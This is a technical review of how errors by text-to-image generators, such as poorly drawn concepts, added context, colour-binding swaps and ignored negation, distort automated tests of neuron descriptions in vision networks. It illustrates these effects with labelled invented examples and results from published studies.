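Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, introduced a describer called Describe-and-Dissect. A captioning model first describes the images that activate the neuron most, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. The selection step then works as follows:

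1. Stable Diffusion draws ten images for each candidate.
2. The network processes all 50 images, and the method ranks them by the neuron's activation.
3. For each candidate, the method squares the ranks of its five best images and averages them. A lower average is better.
4. It combines each candidate's place in this comparison with the CLIP similarity between its generated images and the images that originally activated the neuron. The candidate with the highest combined score becomes the description.

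The ranking uses only the five best of the ten images, which makes it fairly tolerant of drawing failures. If each image has a 60% chance of showing the concept, at least five of the ten will show it about 83% of the time. At 30%, this falls to about 15%. The CLIP comparison is more sensitive to failures because failed images can lower its average over all ten.

LINE, the search method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, is more vulnerable to these errors because it averages over only five images per concept. If each image has a 60% chance of showing the concept, there is a 9% chance that at most one of the five does.

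One example is the search for a description of neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. At the start, "pool table" scored 0.88, "dumbbell" 0.72 and "barbell" 0.62. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the best.

Two rounds later it proposed "weighted axis", because dumbbells and barbells both have a central axis with weights attached. The phrase comes close to describing a barbell, but it scored only 0.16, about a quarter of the score for "barbell". Similarly, "weight bar" scored 0.64 and "heavy bar" 0.18. The neuron was the same each time and the phrases mean nearly the same thing, so much of the difference probably comes from what SDXL drew. The camera and lighting words in prompts such as "a realistic photo of a weighted axis, aerial view, studio lighting" may have overshadowed the concept. Each score is rough, though,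 because each phrase had only five images.

The image generator's failure to draw "weighted axis" probably did not change the winner of this search, because even "barbell" scored far below "weightlifting". The low score could still have misled the language model, because it looks like evidence that the neuron does not respond to bars with weights on them.

LINE also has no good way to recover from such an error. It prompts the language model not to repeat earlier proposals, and even if the model did repeat one, the generator would produce the same images because LINE fixes the random seeds for each concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that such failures are easy to detect because LINE keeps the images. That helps someone reviewing the search afterwards, but nobody checks the images while the search is running.

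More generally, this kind of search favours concepts that activate the neuron and are easy to draw. If failed images act like controls, a concept's AUC exceeds chance by $p(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shown}}-0.5)$, where $p$ is the fraction of its images that show the concept and $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shown}}$ is the AUC for those images alone. A correct description that is hard to draw therefore tends to score lower than an easier one that is only roughly right.

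### Specialised images

A generator trained mostly on ordinary photographs may draw the right thing from the wrong viewpoint. To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on EuroSAT (satellite images) with one trained on Places365 (ordinary scene photographs). They tested their own method, SIEVE, and two other describers, CLIP-Dissect and WWW. The table gives the mean activation rate in per cent.

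| Describer | Ordinary scenes | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 56.9 | 43.2 |
| WWW | 46.8 | 37.4 |
| SIEVE | 84.4 | 75.5 |

All three rates fell by between 9 and 14 percentage points. Ji and colleagues show that the generated images differed visibly from the satellite images in perspective and texture. For example, a river drawn from its bank looks little like a river seen from orbit, so a neuron that responds to the view from orbit may not respond to the view from the bank.

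The generator was probably not the only cause of the drop in activation rate, because the descriptions also seem to have become less accurate. In a text comparison that needed no generated images, the similarity of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions to the correct class names fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and SIEVE's fell from 0.78 to 0.74. The drop in activation rate reflects both worse descriptions and less suitable images, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Measuring activations on real satellite images of the described features would help separate them.

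SIEVE's higher rates also need some caution. The method discards descriptions with activation rates below the initial average, then recalculates the average for the rest. This removes many false descriptions, but also true ones that the generator can't draw. A specialised field may have many of these, and the final rate could be high even if they were lost. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble for LINE with medical and satellite images, because good generators for those fields may not exist.

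### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the right answer is known in advance, so a failure must come from the test. The output neurons of a classifier can serve as positive controls for CoSy. Training makes each of these neurons respond to one class, so the class name should be a correct description.

Kopf and colleagues ran this check on 50 output neurons from each of four networks trained on ImageNet. The average AUC was between 0.98 and 0.99 with the correct class names and near chance with randomly chosen ones. The procedure can therefore separate true from false descriptions when the concepts are ImageNet classes.

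If failed images act like controls, an average AUC of 0.98 also means that the average adherence rate for these names, the share of images in which the class appears, is at least 96%. With more failures, even perfect scores on the other images could not bring the average up to 0.98. In a separate check with six classes, "bulbul" (a songbird) and "half track" (a military vehicle), both less familiar names than "coffee mug", scored above 0.999.

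Even so, the average may hide a few failures. For ResNet-18, the average AUC was 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, at least one of the 50 neurons must have scored about 0.7 or lower. The generator could have drawn the concept wrongly, or the classifier could have learned the class poorly.

The larger limitation is that ImageNet's class names are mostly concrete nouns for often-photographed things, which SDXL draws reliably. A low score for a description like "white areas" or "weighted axis" could still result from SDXL drawing the concept wrongly.

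A better control would use concepts that are as hard to generate as those under test. For texture descriptions, a tester could train a classifier on labelled photographs of textures, with output neurons for "cracked", "chequered" and "woven". If real photographs of chequered surfaces activated the "chequered" neuron but generated images did not, a low CoSy score for "chequered" as a description of another neuron would be little evidence against that description. This control needs labelled photographs, so it is hardest to build for the unusual phrases that led testers to use a generator.

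## Context the prompt did not ask for

Added context, such as the water behind a boat, can spoil a neuron test even if the generator draws every boat correctly.

### Why water comes with the boat

Most photographs of boats show water, but their captions often mention only the boat. A generator trained on such pairs learns to draw water too when the prompt says only "boat". The prompt in a neuron test is just as short and doesn't mention a background. A photograph has to have one, so the generator draws the usual one.

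*Addressing Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation through Factual Image Retrieval* (2024) calls this co-occurrence bias. For example, the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge in winter" produces an image with a lot of snow, which is common in photographs of winter but not in San Francisco. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) lists similar additions, such as oranges in a bowl of apples, a rider who keeps appearing on a horse, and pedestrians in a street with cars. An image like this can meet every request in its prompt, so a check that looks only for the requested objects will pass it.

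Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measure how closely two kinds of object go together in photographs. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of photographs that contain $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. NPMI is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never appear together. Suppose 2% of photographs contain a boat, 10% contain water and 1.9% contain both. (The numbers for boats and water in this section are invented.) The pair is then 9.5 times as common as it would be by chance, and its NPMI is 0.57.

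Co-occurrence weakens Ji and colleagues' argument that testing with generated images resembles an experiment, because the tester chooses only the prompt. Whatever the prompt leaves unspecified follows the same co-occurrences that may have led the describer to confuse boats with water.

### How much generators add

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each generator drew 100 objects, with three images per object. A captioning model then described every image, and Vice and colleagues compared the set of objects in the prompt, $X$, with the set in the caption, $Y$:

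$$H_J=1-\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

The score is 0 if the prompt and the caption name the same objects, and 1 if they have none in common. If the prompt names one object and the caption names that object and one other, the score is 0.5.

The score averaged about 0.55 across all the generators, so the two sets overlapped by 45%. It was 0.56 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.51 for SDXL and 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Omissions also raise the score, but they probably explain little of it for these four models, because a separate classifier recognised the requested object in at least 99% of each model's images. SDXL therefore seems to have added about one noticeable thing per image. That estimate is rough because a caption can leave out a background such as water or use a different word for the requested object.

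The score fell by only 0.07 in the two years between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 Large, although generators became much better at following prompts. More recent generators still added objects even when Abdoli and colleagues gave them prompts that described whole scenes. A one-word neuron description leaves much more for the generator to fill in.

Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a set of generated scenes that show usual or unusual combinations of objects. Their first images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had cropped objects and clutter that the prompts did not mention. They then wrote captions that specified a minimalist scene and the position of every object. Even so, only 44.6% of the scenes entered the benchmark. The exclusions also included scenes with missing objects and scenes cut to make some groups equal in size, so this figure doesn't measure how often the generator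 added something. But it does suggest that a careful tester should expect to discard many images.

### A water neuron that passes as a boat neuron

Suppose a neuron's activation is a simple sum:

$$a=b\,B+w\,W$$

$B$ is 1 if the image contains a boat and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the same for water. Let $q$ be the share of the generated boat images that contain water, and $q_0$ the share of control images that do. If every generated image shows a boat and few control images do, the mean activation on the generated images exceeds the control mean by

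$$\Delta\approx b+w\,(q-q_0).$$

Now take a neuron that responds only to water, with $b=0$ and $w=4$. If 95% of the generated images and 10% of the control images contain water, then

$$\Delta=4\times(0.95-0.10)=3.4 .$$

None of this shift comes from boats, but the usual scores make "boat" look like a good description. The standard deviation of the control activations is $4\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=1.2$, so the MAD is 2.8. The AUC is about 0.93 if ties count as half, as high as CLIP-Dissect's average on ResNet-18. The correct description, "water", would score only slightly higher, with a shift of 3.6 and an AUC of 0.95. If the describer never proposed "water", the result would not reveal the mistake.

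Generating more images would make the estimate of 3.4 more precise, but the equation would still have two unknowns. A neuron with $b=3.4$ and $w=0$ produces the same shift, and so does one with $b=1.7$ and $w=2$.

Added context can also make a true description look false. Suppose a neuron responds to horses with an activation of 4, but a rider lowers the activation to 1. If the generator puts a rider on 80% of its horses, the mean activation on the generated images is 1.6, and "horse" looks like a weak description.

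### Separating the boat from the water

To estimate $b$ and $w$ separately, a tester needs images in which boats and water don't always go together. The standard design has four groups of images, one for each combination of boat or no boat with water or no water. The prompts could be "a boat on a lake", "a boat in a driveway", "an empty lake" and "an empty driveway". The table gives the mean activations of four invented neurons if every image matches its prompt. The last column gives the shift each neuron would show in the ordinary test of the description "boat".

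| What the neuron responds to | Boat on lake | Boat in driveway | Empty lake | Empty driveway | Shift for "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Boats | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Both, separately ($b=w=2$) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Boats only when on water | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |

The ordinary test can hardly tell these neurons apart, especially since the tester doesn't know in advance how strongly the neuron responds to anything. The four groups separate them clearly. (The last neuron doesn't fit the simple sum and needs an extra term for images that contain both boat and water.)

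However, this design also relies on the generator. A boat in a driveway is an unusual request, and some of the images may contain water anyway. Suppose 30% do. The water neuron then averages $0.3\times4=1.2$ on the driveway images with boats and 0 on those without, which looks like a response to boats. With 50 images per group, the standard error of the 1.2 is only about 0.26, so the false effect would be statistically significant. The two lake groups would show no difference, so a tester might conclude that the neuron responds to boats only on land.

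The error has the same form as before. If $l_1$ is the share of boat-in-driveway images that contain water and $l_0$ is the share of empty-driveway images that do, the apparent effect of the boat is $b+w(l_1-l_0)$. The new prompts reduce the false effect from 3.4 to 1.2. Adding "without water" to the prompt is also unreliable, because generators often draw what the prompt excludes.

### Sorting images by what they show

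The false effect disappears if the tester groups the images by their content instead of their prompts. In the example, 15 of the 50 images of boats in driveways contain water, so they belong with the boats on lakes. The other 35 have a mean activation of 0, the same as the empty driveways. The prompts are still useful for producing images of boats with and without water.

This works only if the sorting is accurate. If the checker misses the water in a fifth of the images that contain it, 3 of the 15 stay in the wrong group, and the mean for boats without water is $3\times4/38\approx0.32$ instead of 0. Errors that depend on the context do more harm, as when a detector infers a boat from the water around it.

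Gairola and colleagues used a detector called Grounding DINO to reject scenes with unrequested or duplicate objects, then used two other models, SAM3 and OWLv2, to find anything it had missed. If these models found an extra object, the researchers excluded any detections in that part of the image. They dropped the scene if it was meant to show an unusual combination of objects and the extra object had a positive NPMI with one of the requested ones.

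A tester can't ignore part of an image so easily in a neuron test, because CoSy averages the neuron's activation over the whole image. The tester has to drop the image or move it to another group. The tester also needs to check for more things than Gairola and colleagues did. They calculated NPMI for the 80 object categories in COCO, which include boats but not water.

Sorting the images can't remove a confound that nobody thought to check for. For example, a boat in a driveway usually sits on a trailer, so a neuron that responds to trailers would activate on images of boats in driveways but not on images of empty driveways. Using several dry settings, such as a showroom, a museum and a field, makes it less likely that the same extra object appears with the boat in all of them.

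### What prompt templates can do

A prompt template affects how much context the generator adds. CoSy's template for objects specifies a close-up, which leaves less room for a background. But Kopf and colleagues chose it because its images were similar to real photographs, and that similarity could not reveal added context. Real photographs of boats usually contain water, so a template that produces water may score higher for that reason. With SDXL, the close-up template had a CLIP similarity of 0.72, three plainer wordings scored 0.70 or 0.71, and "a painting of [concept]" scored 0.64. The differences between the four best wordings were small compared with the standard deviation of 0.08.

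A close-up probably reduces the effect of the background without eliminating it. If a water neuron's activation is proportional to the share of the image that is water, going from a wider view with 40% water to a close-up with 10% reduces the activation to a quarter. A close-up can also cut off so much of the boat that only some planks remain, and a boat neuron may not respond to those.

The object template of Astolfi and colleagues is a poor choice for this problem because it asks for the object in action and in its natural setting, which for a boat means on water. Their texture template asks for the texture to fill the frame, which removes most of the background. However, it also encourages "rich, colorful surfaces", so a neuron that responds to bright colours could be mistaken for a detector of woven fabric.

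LINE's random camera angles range from an extreme close-up to an aerial view, and an aerial view of a boat may well be mostly water.

Prompting for a plain white background would remove the water if the generator complied. But all the images would then share a white background, and some neurons respond to white areas. The tester could correct for this by using other objects on white backgrounds as controls. The tester could also try the description with two templates, one asking for a natural setting and one for a plain background. If "boat" scores high in the natural setting and low on the plain background, the setting probably produced much of the response.

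### Removing the concept with an image editor

Another approach is to start with a photograph that activates the neuron, remove the concept with an image editor, and measure the activation again. If the rest of the photograph stays the same, the context can't explain a change in activation.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this with some of LINE's descriptions of neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. They gave photographs to Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an image-editing model, with the prompt "Remove the {concept} from the image". Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to almost zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the barometer neuron.

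Other edits failed because the editor did not fully remove the concept from two photographs for neuron 168 and one for neuron 1099. For neuron 489, it changed unrelated parts of the scene, and the activation rose after one of the six edits. The edited images also sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found that this alone could lower the activation. They conclude that someone has to inspect the edited images.

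If the editor fails to remove the concept from the image, the activation may stay high and make a true description look false. A change in resolution lowers the activation whatever the editor removed, so it can make a false description look true. As a control, the editor could remove something irrelevant from the same photograph to show how far the activation falls.

Even the successful examples leave some doubt about what caused the drop in activation. An editor that removes a steam train may also remove its smoke, and the neuron could have been responding to the smoke. For the boat neuron, the tester should make two edits, one that removes the boat and leaves the lake, and one that replaces the lake with tarmac and leaves the boat. A neuron that responds to water would stay active after the first edit but not after the second.

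Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to remove concepts from photographs, such as the grass from a picture of a golf ball. To check the edits, they compared the fall in the concept's estimated importance with the fall in the classifier's probability for the correct class, and found a rank correlation of 0.66. This is only moderate evidence that the edits worked as intended, because accidental damage to the photograph could lower both numbers.

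They also found that removing a concept changed its importance by an average of 0.031 when they defined the concept with real photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 when they used generated images. The generated images may have partly represented context that the edit left in place, which would explain the smaller change. Their lower variety could also explain it.

### When context is part of what the neuron detects

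So far this section has treated the water as a confound, but a network that has seen boats almost only on water may have learned boats and water as a single pattern. Testing its neurons with images of boats in driveways would then underrate a description that works well on ordinary photographs.

There is good evidence that vision models rely on context. Gairola and colleagues tested models from five families on COCO photographs in which an object appeared with either typical or atypical accompanying objects. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower when the accompanying objects were atypical. The effect was much larger for one classifier, a fine-tuned DINOv3, on generated scenes in which the object appeared with four others. Its F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, was 88.6 when the other objects were typical and 48.0 when they were atypical.

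Poor drawing doesn't seem to explain such results. In a separate check on an earlier version of the benchmark, people recognised 98.3% of the main objects when they appeared alone and 97.3% when they appeared with objects that never accompany them in COCO's training photographs. DINOv3's rate fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. After training on images with extra objects pasted in, it recognised 96.0% in the unusual combinations, so training affects how much a model depends on context.

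This evidence has limited relevance to boats and water, because the companions were other objects and water is usually a boat's background. When the scene contained a single object and only the background varied, DINOv3 scored 91.3 with typical backgrounds and 92.0 with atypical ones. The scores also describe the output of whole models, and a model could depend on context even if one of its neurons responded only to water and another only to boats.

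Comparing the four groups of images, sorted by content, can show which description fits a particular neuron. If empty lakes activate it as strongly as lakes with boats, "boat" is the wrong description, even if boats and water often appear together. If the neuron responds only when both are present, the water is part of what it detects, and the description should be "boat on water". If boats activate it equally with and without water, "boat" is correct and the water in the generated images did not affect the test.

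The defence also fails for the water neuron on ordinary photographs. In the invented collection, 10% of the photographs contain water, but only 1.9% contain both water and a boat. The description "boat" would therefore miss 81% of the photographs that activate the neuron.

Photographs of empty lakes are easy to find, so a tester could check this case without a generator. Many other combinations are too rare to check this way. Of all the pairs of categories in COCO, 15.5% never appear together in its 117,266 annotated training photographs, and 49.1% never do in its validation set. The tester has to generate images of those pairs. The generator was also trained on the fewest examples of them, so its images need the most careful checking.

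## Errors in combining objects, attributes and logical words

In a binding error, the image contains every requested object and colour but pairs them wrongly. For example, the prompt "a red cube beside a blue sphere" might produce a blue cube beside a red sphere. Images can also fail to match descriptions that join concepts with AND, OR or NOT, because these words often have little effect on the generated image.

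### From the prompt to the image

A diffusion generator turns the prompt into an image in roughly four steps:

1. A text encoder splits the prompt into words or parts of words and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. SDXL uses text encoders from CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add T5, an encoder trained on language alone.
2. The generator starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step.
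3. At every step, each region of the unfinished image takes in information from the words through a mechanism called attention. The region gives each word a weight and receives the weighted average of the words' vectors.
4. This average influences what the region becomes, and the next step starts from the result.

For a region $r$, the average is

$$o_r=\sum_w \alpha_{rw}\,v_w,\qquad \sum_w \alpha_{rw}=1,$$

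where $v_w$ is the vector for word $w$ and $\alpha_{rw}$ is the weight that the region gives it. The regions that will become the sphere should give "blue" a high weight and "red" almost none, but nothing in the formula forces them to. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes attention as a soft mixing process with no rule that keeps objects apart, so features often bleed from one to another.

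### Where colours leak or swap

These errors can start in the text encoder. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian et al., 2026) describes CLIP's encoder as behaving like a bag of words, capturing which concepts a caption contains but losing which belong together. "A red cube beside a blue sphere" and "a blue cube beside a red sphere" contain the same words, so CLIP represents them almost identically. T5 preserves more of the structure, yet generators that use it still make binding errors. *ORCA* concludes that the information is there, but that training doesn't reward the generator for connecting it to the right parts of the image. Adding such a reward brought the largest gains in binding, spatial relations and prompts with several objects. The models tested were small, with a best GenEval score of 0.291, so the result may not carry over to generators that score around 0.90.

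*DifFRACT* (2026) traced a colour leak inside a generator. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the features that made the cup blue came mostly from the word "blue", but a few weak ones came from "red". Amplifying these weak features turned the cup red for three of five random starting points. For the other two, the weak features were absent, and the same intervention coloured the background instead. The experiment shows that colour can leak this way, but because the amplification was strong, it doesn't show how often this causes errors in normal use.

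Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, attribute these errors to unfavourable starting noise and early mistakes that later steps don't correct. This fits the dependence on the starting point and explains why one prompt can give both correct and swapped images. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studied generators used in reverse, to judge which caption fits an image, and traced binding errors to another cause, colours and objects that often occur together in training. A generator may therefore swap "a green banana beside a yellow car" more often than "a yellow banana beside a green car".

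Most early explanations and fixes concerned attention. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* recounts three studies from 2023. Hertz and colleagues showed that attention between words and image regions sets the layout of the image, and Feng and colleagues showed that it also binds attributes to objects. Rassin and colleagues used the grammar of the prompt to match each attribute's attention to that of its noun. These fixes work during image generation and need no retraining.

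These fixes have not solved the problem. *Color Bind* (2025) found much larger colour errors with several coloured objects than with one, and the fixes struggled as well. One separated the attention of different objects so strictly that it exaggerated the difference between colours meant to be similar. For newer generators such as FLUX, in which words and image regions attend to each other, *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) cites research attributing these errors to an imbalance between the two kinds of attention. In Wang and colleagues' method, a vision-language model inspects the unfinished image and lists what is missing or wrong, then the generator goes back a step and redraws. This method follows prompts better than earlier ones, but it also makes every image depend partly on a second model's judgement.

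### What swaps do to a paired test

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 when an image contains a red cube and 0 otherwise. (The neurons and error rates in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The ordinary CoSy test can't distinguish it from a neuron that responds to anything red, because both activate on images of red cubes. A paired test can distinguish them by using a second prompt with the colours swapped. The tester generates images for "a red cube beside a blue sphere" and "a blue cube beside a red sphere", then subtracts the second mean activation from the first to get a contrast. Because both prompts name the same colours and shapes, a neuron for red or for cubes has a contrast of 0 if every image is correct, while the red-cube neuron has a contrast of 4.

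Now let the generator swap the colours in a share $e$ of the images for each prompt. The first prompt then yields a red cube in only $1-e$ of its images, and the second yields one in $e$ of its images, so

$$\text{contrast}=4(1-e)-4e=4(1-2e).$$

At $e=0.25$ the contrast is 2, half its true value. At $e=0.5$ it is 0, and the neuron's response looks unrelated to which object is red. With more swaps the contrast becomes negative, and the neuron looks like a detector of red spheres. The ordinary test is less affected, since at $e=0.25$ the mean for the first prompt falls only from 4 to 3. The contrast in the paired test falls by twice as much because each swap lowers one mean and raises the other.

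If the prompts have different swap rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, as the generator's learned colour associations would suggest, the contrast is $4(1-e_1-e_2)$. A tester who knows the rates can divide by $1-e_1-e_2$ to recover the 4, but this magnifies the random error. With 50 images per prompt and $e_1=e_2=0.25$, the contrast is 2 with a standard error of about 0.35, and the corrected value is 4 with a standard error of about 0.7. The tester can't get the rates from benchmark scores, because a missing object and a swapped colour are scored as the same failure.

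### How a "red" neuron can pass as a "red cube" neuron

Colour leaks can give a plain "red" neuron a false contrast, but swaps alone can't, because a swapped image still contains something red. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 whenever anything in the image is red and 0 otherwise, and the generator spreads the cube's colour to the sphere in half of the images. For "a red cube beside a blue sphere", every image contains red, so the mean activation is 4. For "a blue cube beside a red sphere", half of the images show two blue objects and no red, so the mean is 2.

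The contrast is 2, the same as for the true red-cube neuron when a quarter of its images are swapped. A tester who sees only this number can't tell whether swaps lowered a red-cube detector's contrast or leaks raised a red detector's.

Using only the correctly coloured images separates the red neuron from the red-cube neuron, because the red neuron's contrast falls to 0 and the red-cube neuron's rises to 4. Reversing the order of the objects in the prompts may also help. If the generator spreads the colour of whichever object comes first, putting the sphere first gives the red neuron a contrast of −2, and the average over both orders is 0. But the false contrast remains if the cube's colour spreads in either order.

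### Descriptions with AND and OR

INVERT's logical formulas combine the labels of whole images, so "red AND cube" is true of any image labelled with both, including one of a red sphere and a blue cube. A generator given the same words will probably draw a red cube, so its images would test a narrower description than the one INVERT found.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested such formulas with CoSy by replacing the operators with words. They also joined LINE's three best concepts with AND. The table gives averages over six combinations of network and training data, with 100 neurons each. The last row uses real images instead of generated ones. It shows the correlation between a neuron's activations and each image's similarity to the description, as measured by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

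| Score | INVERT, one label | INVERT, three labels | LINE, one concept | LINE, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| MAD | 1.81 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Correlation | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.072 |

Higher scores for the longer descriptions don't show that a neuron needs all three concepts. LINE lists each concept because it activated the neuron when drawn without the others. For neuron 1277 of a ResNet-50, the top two concepts were "geyser", with a mean activation of 3.77, and "oxygen mask", with 2.90. Both exceed 2.23, the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach. Joining them with OR would be much closer than joining them with AND, which would mean that the neuron responds only when a geyser and an oxygen mask appear together, and the separate scores rule that out.

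Drawing three concepts at once should raise the AUC, because each extra concept is another chance to include something that activates the neuron. Suppose any one of three concepts fully activates a neuron, and the generator draws each successfully in 70% of images. If images without any of them act like controls, a single concept has an AUC of 0.85. With all three in the prompt, about 97% of images contain at least one, and the AUC rises to 0.99. Extra concepts also help when the describer is unsure which label is right. For INVERT, the standard deviation of the AUC across neurons fell from 0.17 to 0.12 with three labels, which fits the idea that the extra labels mostly raised the AUC of neurons whose first label had failed.

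The rise in correlation is better evidence that the longer descriptions cover more of what the neurons respond to, because it doesn't depend on a generator. But it isn't evidence for AND over OR, because an image that matches only one of the three concepts can still resemble the whole phrase. The correlations are also very small. For the DINOv3 network, going from one concept to three lowered the AUC of LINE's descriptions from 0.94 to 0.92 but raised the correlation from 0.032 to 0.047, so the two measures don't always rise together. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept the single concept as their main result, partly because the three can be synonyms. For example, another ResNet-50 neuron had "chameleon" as its first concept and a kind of African chameleon as its second.

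To test a description that joins concepts with AND, the tester can use the same design as for boats and water, with images of each concept alone and images of all the concepts together.

A description that contains "or" needs a separate prompt for each option. Given the prompt "a cat or a dog", a generator might draw cats in 90% of the images. A neuron that responds only to cats would then have an AUC of about 0.95, and the false description "cat or dog" would pass. If the tester generates 50 cats and 50 dogs and scores each set separately, the dog images have an AUC of 0.5, which shows that the description is wrong.

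### Descriptions with NOT

Negation is the hardest of the three words for generators. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on 11 generators. An image counted as correct only if it showed every named object, so a generator couldn't succeed by leaving out the cup. Accuracy on a single statement about colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt negated it. The most common failure, at 41.5% of all failed statements, was drawing what the prompt ruled out.

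A cup can be many colours other than red, so a generator that ignored the phrase "non-red" would probably produce a cup that isn't red more than 31% of the time. Including the word "red" in the prompt seems to make a red cup more likely, even after "non". Elfatairy and colleagues didn't test a prompt with the colour left out, which would have measured this effect directly.

The drop was much smaller for some relations. Accuracy for "near" and "far from" fell from 45.8% to 43.2%. Negated statements about depth scored slightly higher than positive ones, largely because "not behind" counts as correct when two objects are at about the same depth.

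Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared images generated from a positive prompt and its negated version, such as a jungle clearing with a tiger and one without. The most direct evidence comes from nine people who judged images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image generated from 300 prompt pairs. They saw the unwanted concept in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts. The concept appeared for the negated prompt but not for the positive one in only 0.5% of cases, so the generators usually fail to remove the concept but rarely reverse the prompts' meaning. The annotators' agreement was limited, and the automatic scores matched their verdicts on individual pairs poorly, so these percentages are more reliable than the benchmark's finer comparisons.

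When an image generator fails to apply a NOT, a neuron test can reject a true description and support a false one. Suppose the description is "street AND NOT car", and cars appear in 87% of the images generated for "a street without cars". A neuron that has an activation of 4 on streets without cars and 0 on other images will average about 0.5 on these images, so its true description will look false. A neuron that has an activation of 4 on cars will average about 3.5, so the test will support the description even though the neuron detects cars.

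The simplest remedy is to describe what should be in the image rather than what should not. In automatic scoring by Gautam and colleagues, generators scored higher when prompts used opposites, such as "dirty" for "not clean", than when they used "no" or "not". FLUX.2 scored 0.058 with opposites and 0.027 with "no" or "not", on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even the better score is very low, so the images still need checking.

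Many generators also accept a negative prompt, a separate list of content to steer away from. A neuron test only needs the unwanted content to be gone, so the generator doesn't have to understand "not". Replacing the text encoder seems to help less. When Elfatairy and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, overall accuracy went from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also differed in another setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

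A tester can often check INVERT's formulas without the generator. For "street AND NOT car", the tester can use the labels that produced the formula to find real photographs that satisfy it, preferably ones that INVERT didn't use.

### Several logical constraints at once

A long formula can combine these difficulties. With two positive statements and one negated one, the best generator Elfatairy and colleagues tested got 17.9% of images right.

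*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested logical words in prompts for scenes of plain cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt gave the number of objects and one or more constraints, such as "Every blue object is not in r3", where r3 is a quarter of the scene. Two annotators marked every object in the 3,887 images, and a program checked the constraints against their marks. The table gives the percentage of images that met the whole prompt.

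| Generator | One constraint | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 85 | 48 | 20 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 58 | 20 | 0 |

If Gemini-3-Pro-Image met each constraint independently, it would succeed about 61% of the time with three constraints and 38% with six. Its actual rates were lower, so combining constraints added to the difficulty. Some failures were due to miscounting. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the number of objects, GPT-Image-2's success rate with one constraint rose from 58% to 83%, while Gemini-3-Pro-Image's rose only from 85% to 89%. They used a low-quality setting for GPT-Image-2 to save money, so it may be capable of more.

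Gemini-3-Pro-Image did best on constraints on single objects, with 91% to 98% success. It reached 67% on rules requiring a sphere behind every cube, and did worst, at 53%, on conditional relations such as "only red objects can be to the right of any object". Few neuron descriptions contain rules like these. The result matters more for a description such as "animals, but only when they stand in front of a fence", where the generator has to meet the condition for every animal it draws.

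Contradictory descriptions are another risk, because a describer that joins labels mechanically can produce a combination that no image could satisfy. Abraham and colleagues told the generators to return an empty scene for contradictory prompts. Gemini-3-Pro-Image did so for 23% of them, and the other generators did so for at most 2%. In a neuron test, the generator would usually draw something anyway, and the description would receive a score like any other.

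### Colour, size and position in the monkey-neuron study

*Letting the neural code speak* depends more than most studies on the image generator following descriptions exactly. It covers 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area, using computer models that predict each neuron's response to any image. The descriptions are whole paragraphs. One specifies "a dark colored object", a pale background and a size of 20–60% of the image.

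Gemini 3 Pro turned each description into 15 detailed prompts, with instructions to keep strictly to the colours of the feature and the background and to use the smallest size the description allowed. Imagen 4 generated one image per prompt. The experimenters rotated, shifted and rescaled each image before choosing the best version.

The best image produced a response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural photographs in 96.1% of neurons in each area. Random photographs, rotated and shifted in the same way, did so in about 8% of V1 neurons and 9% of V4 neurons. The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons.

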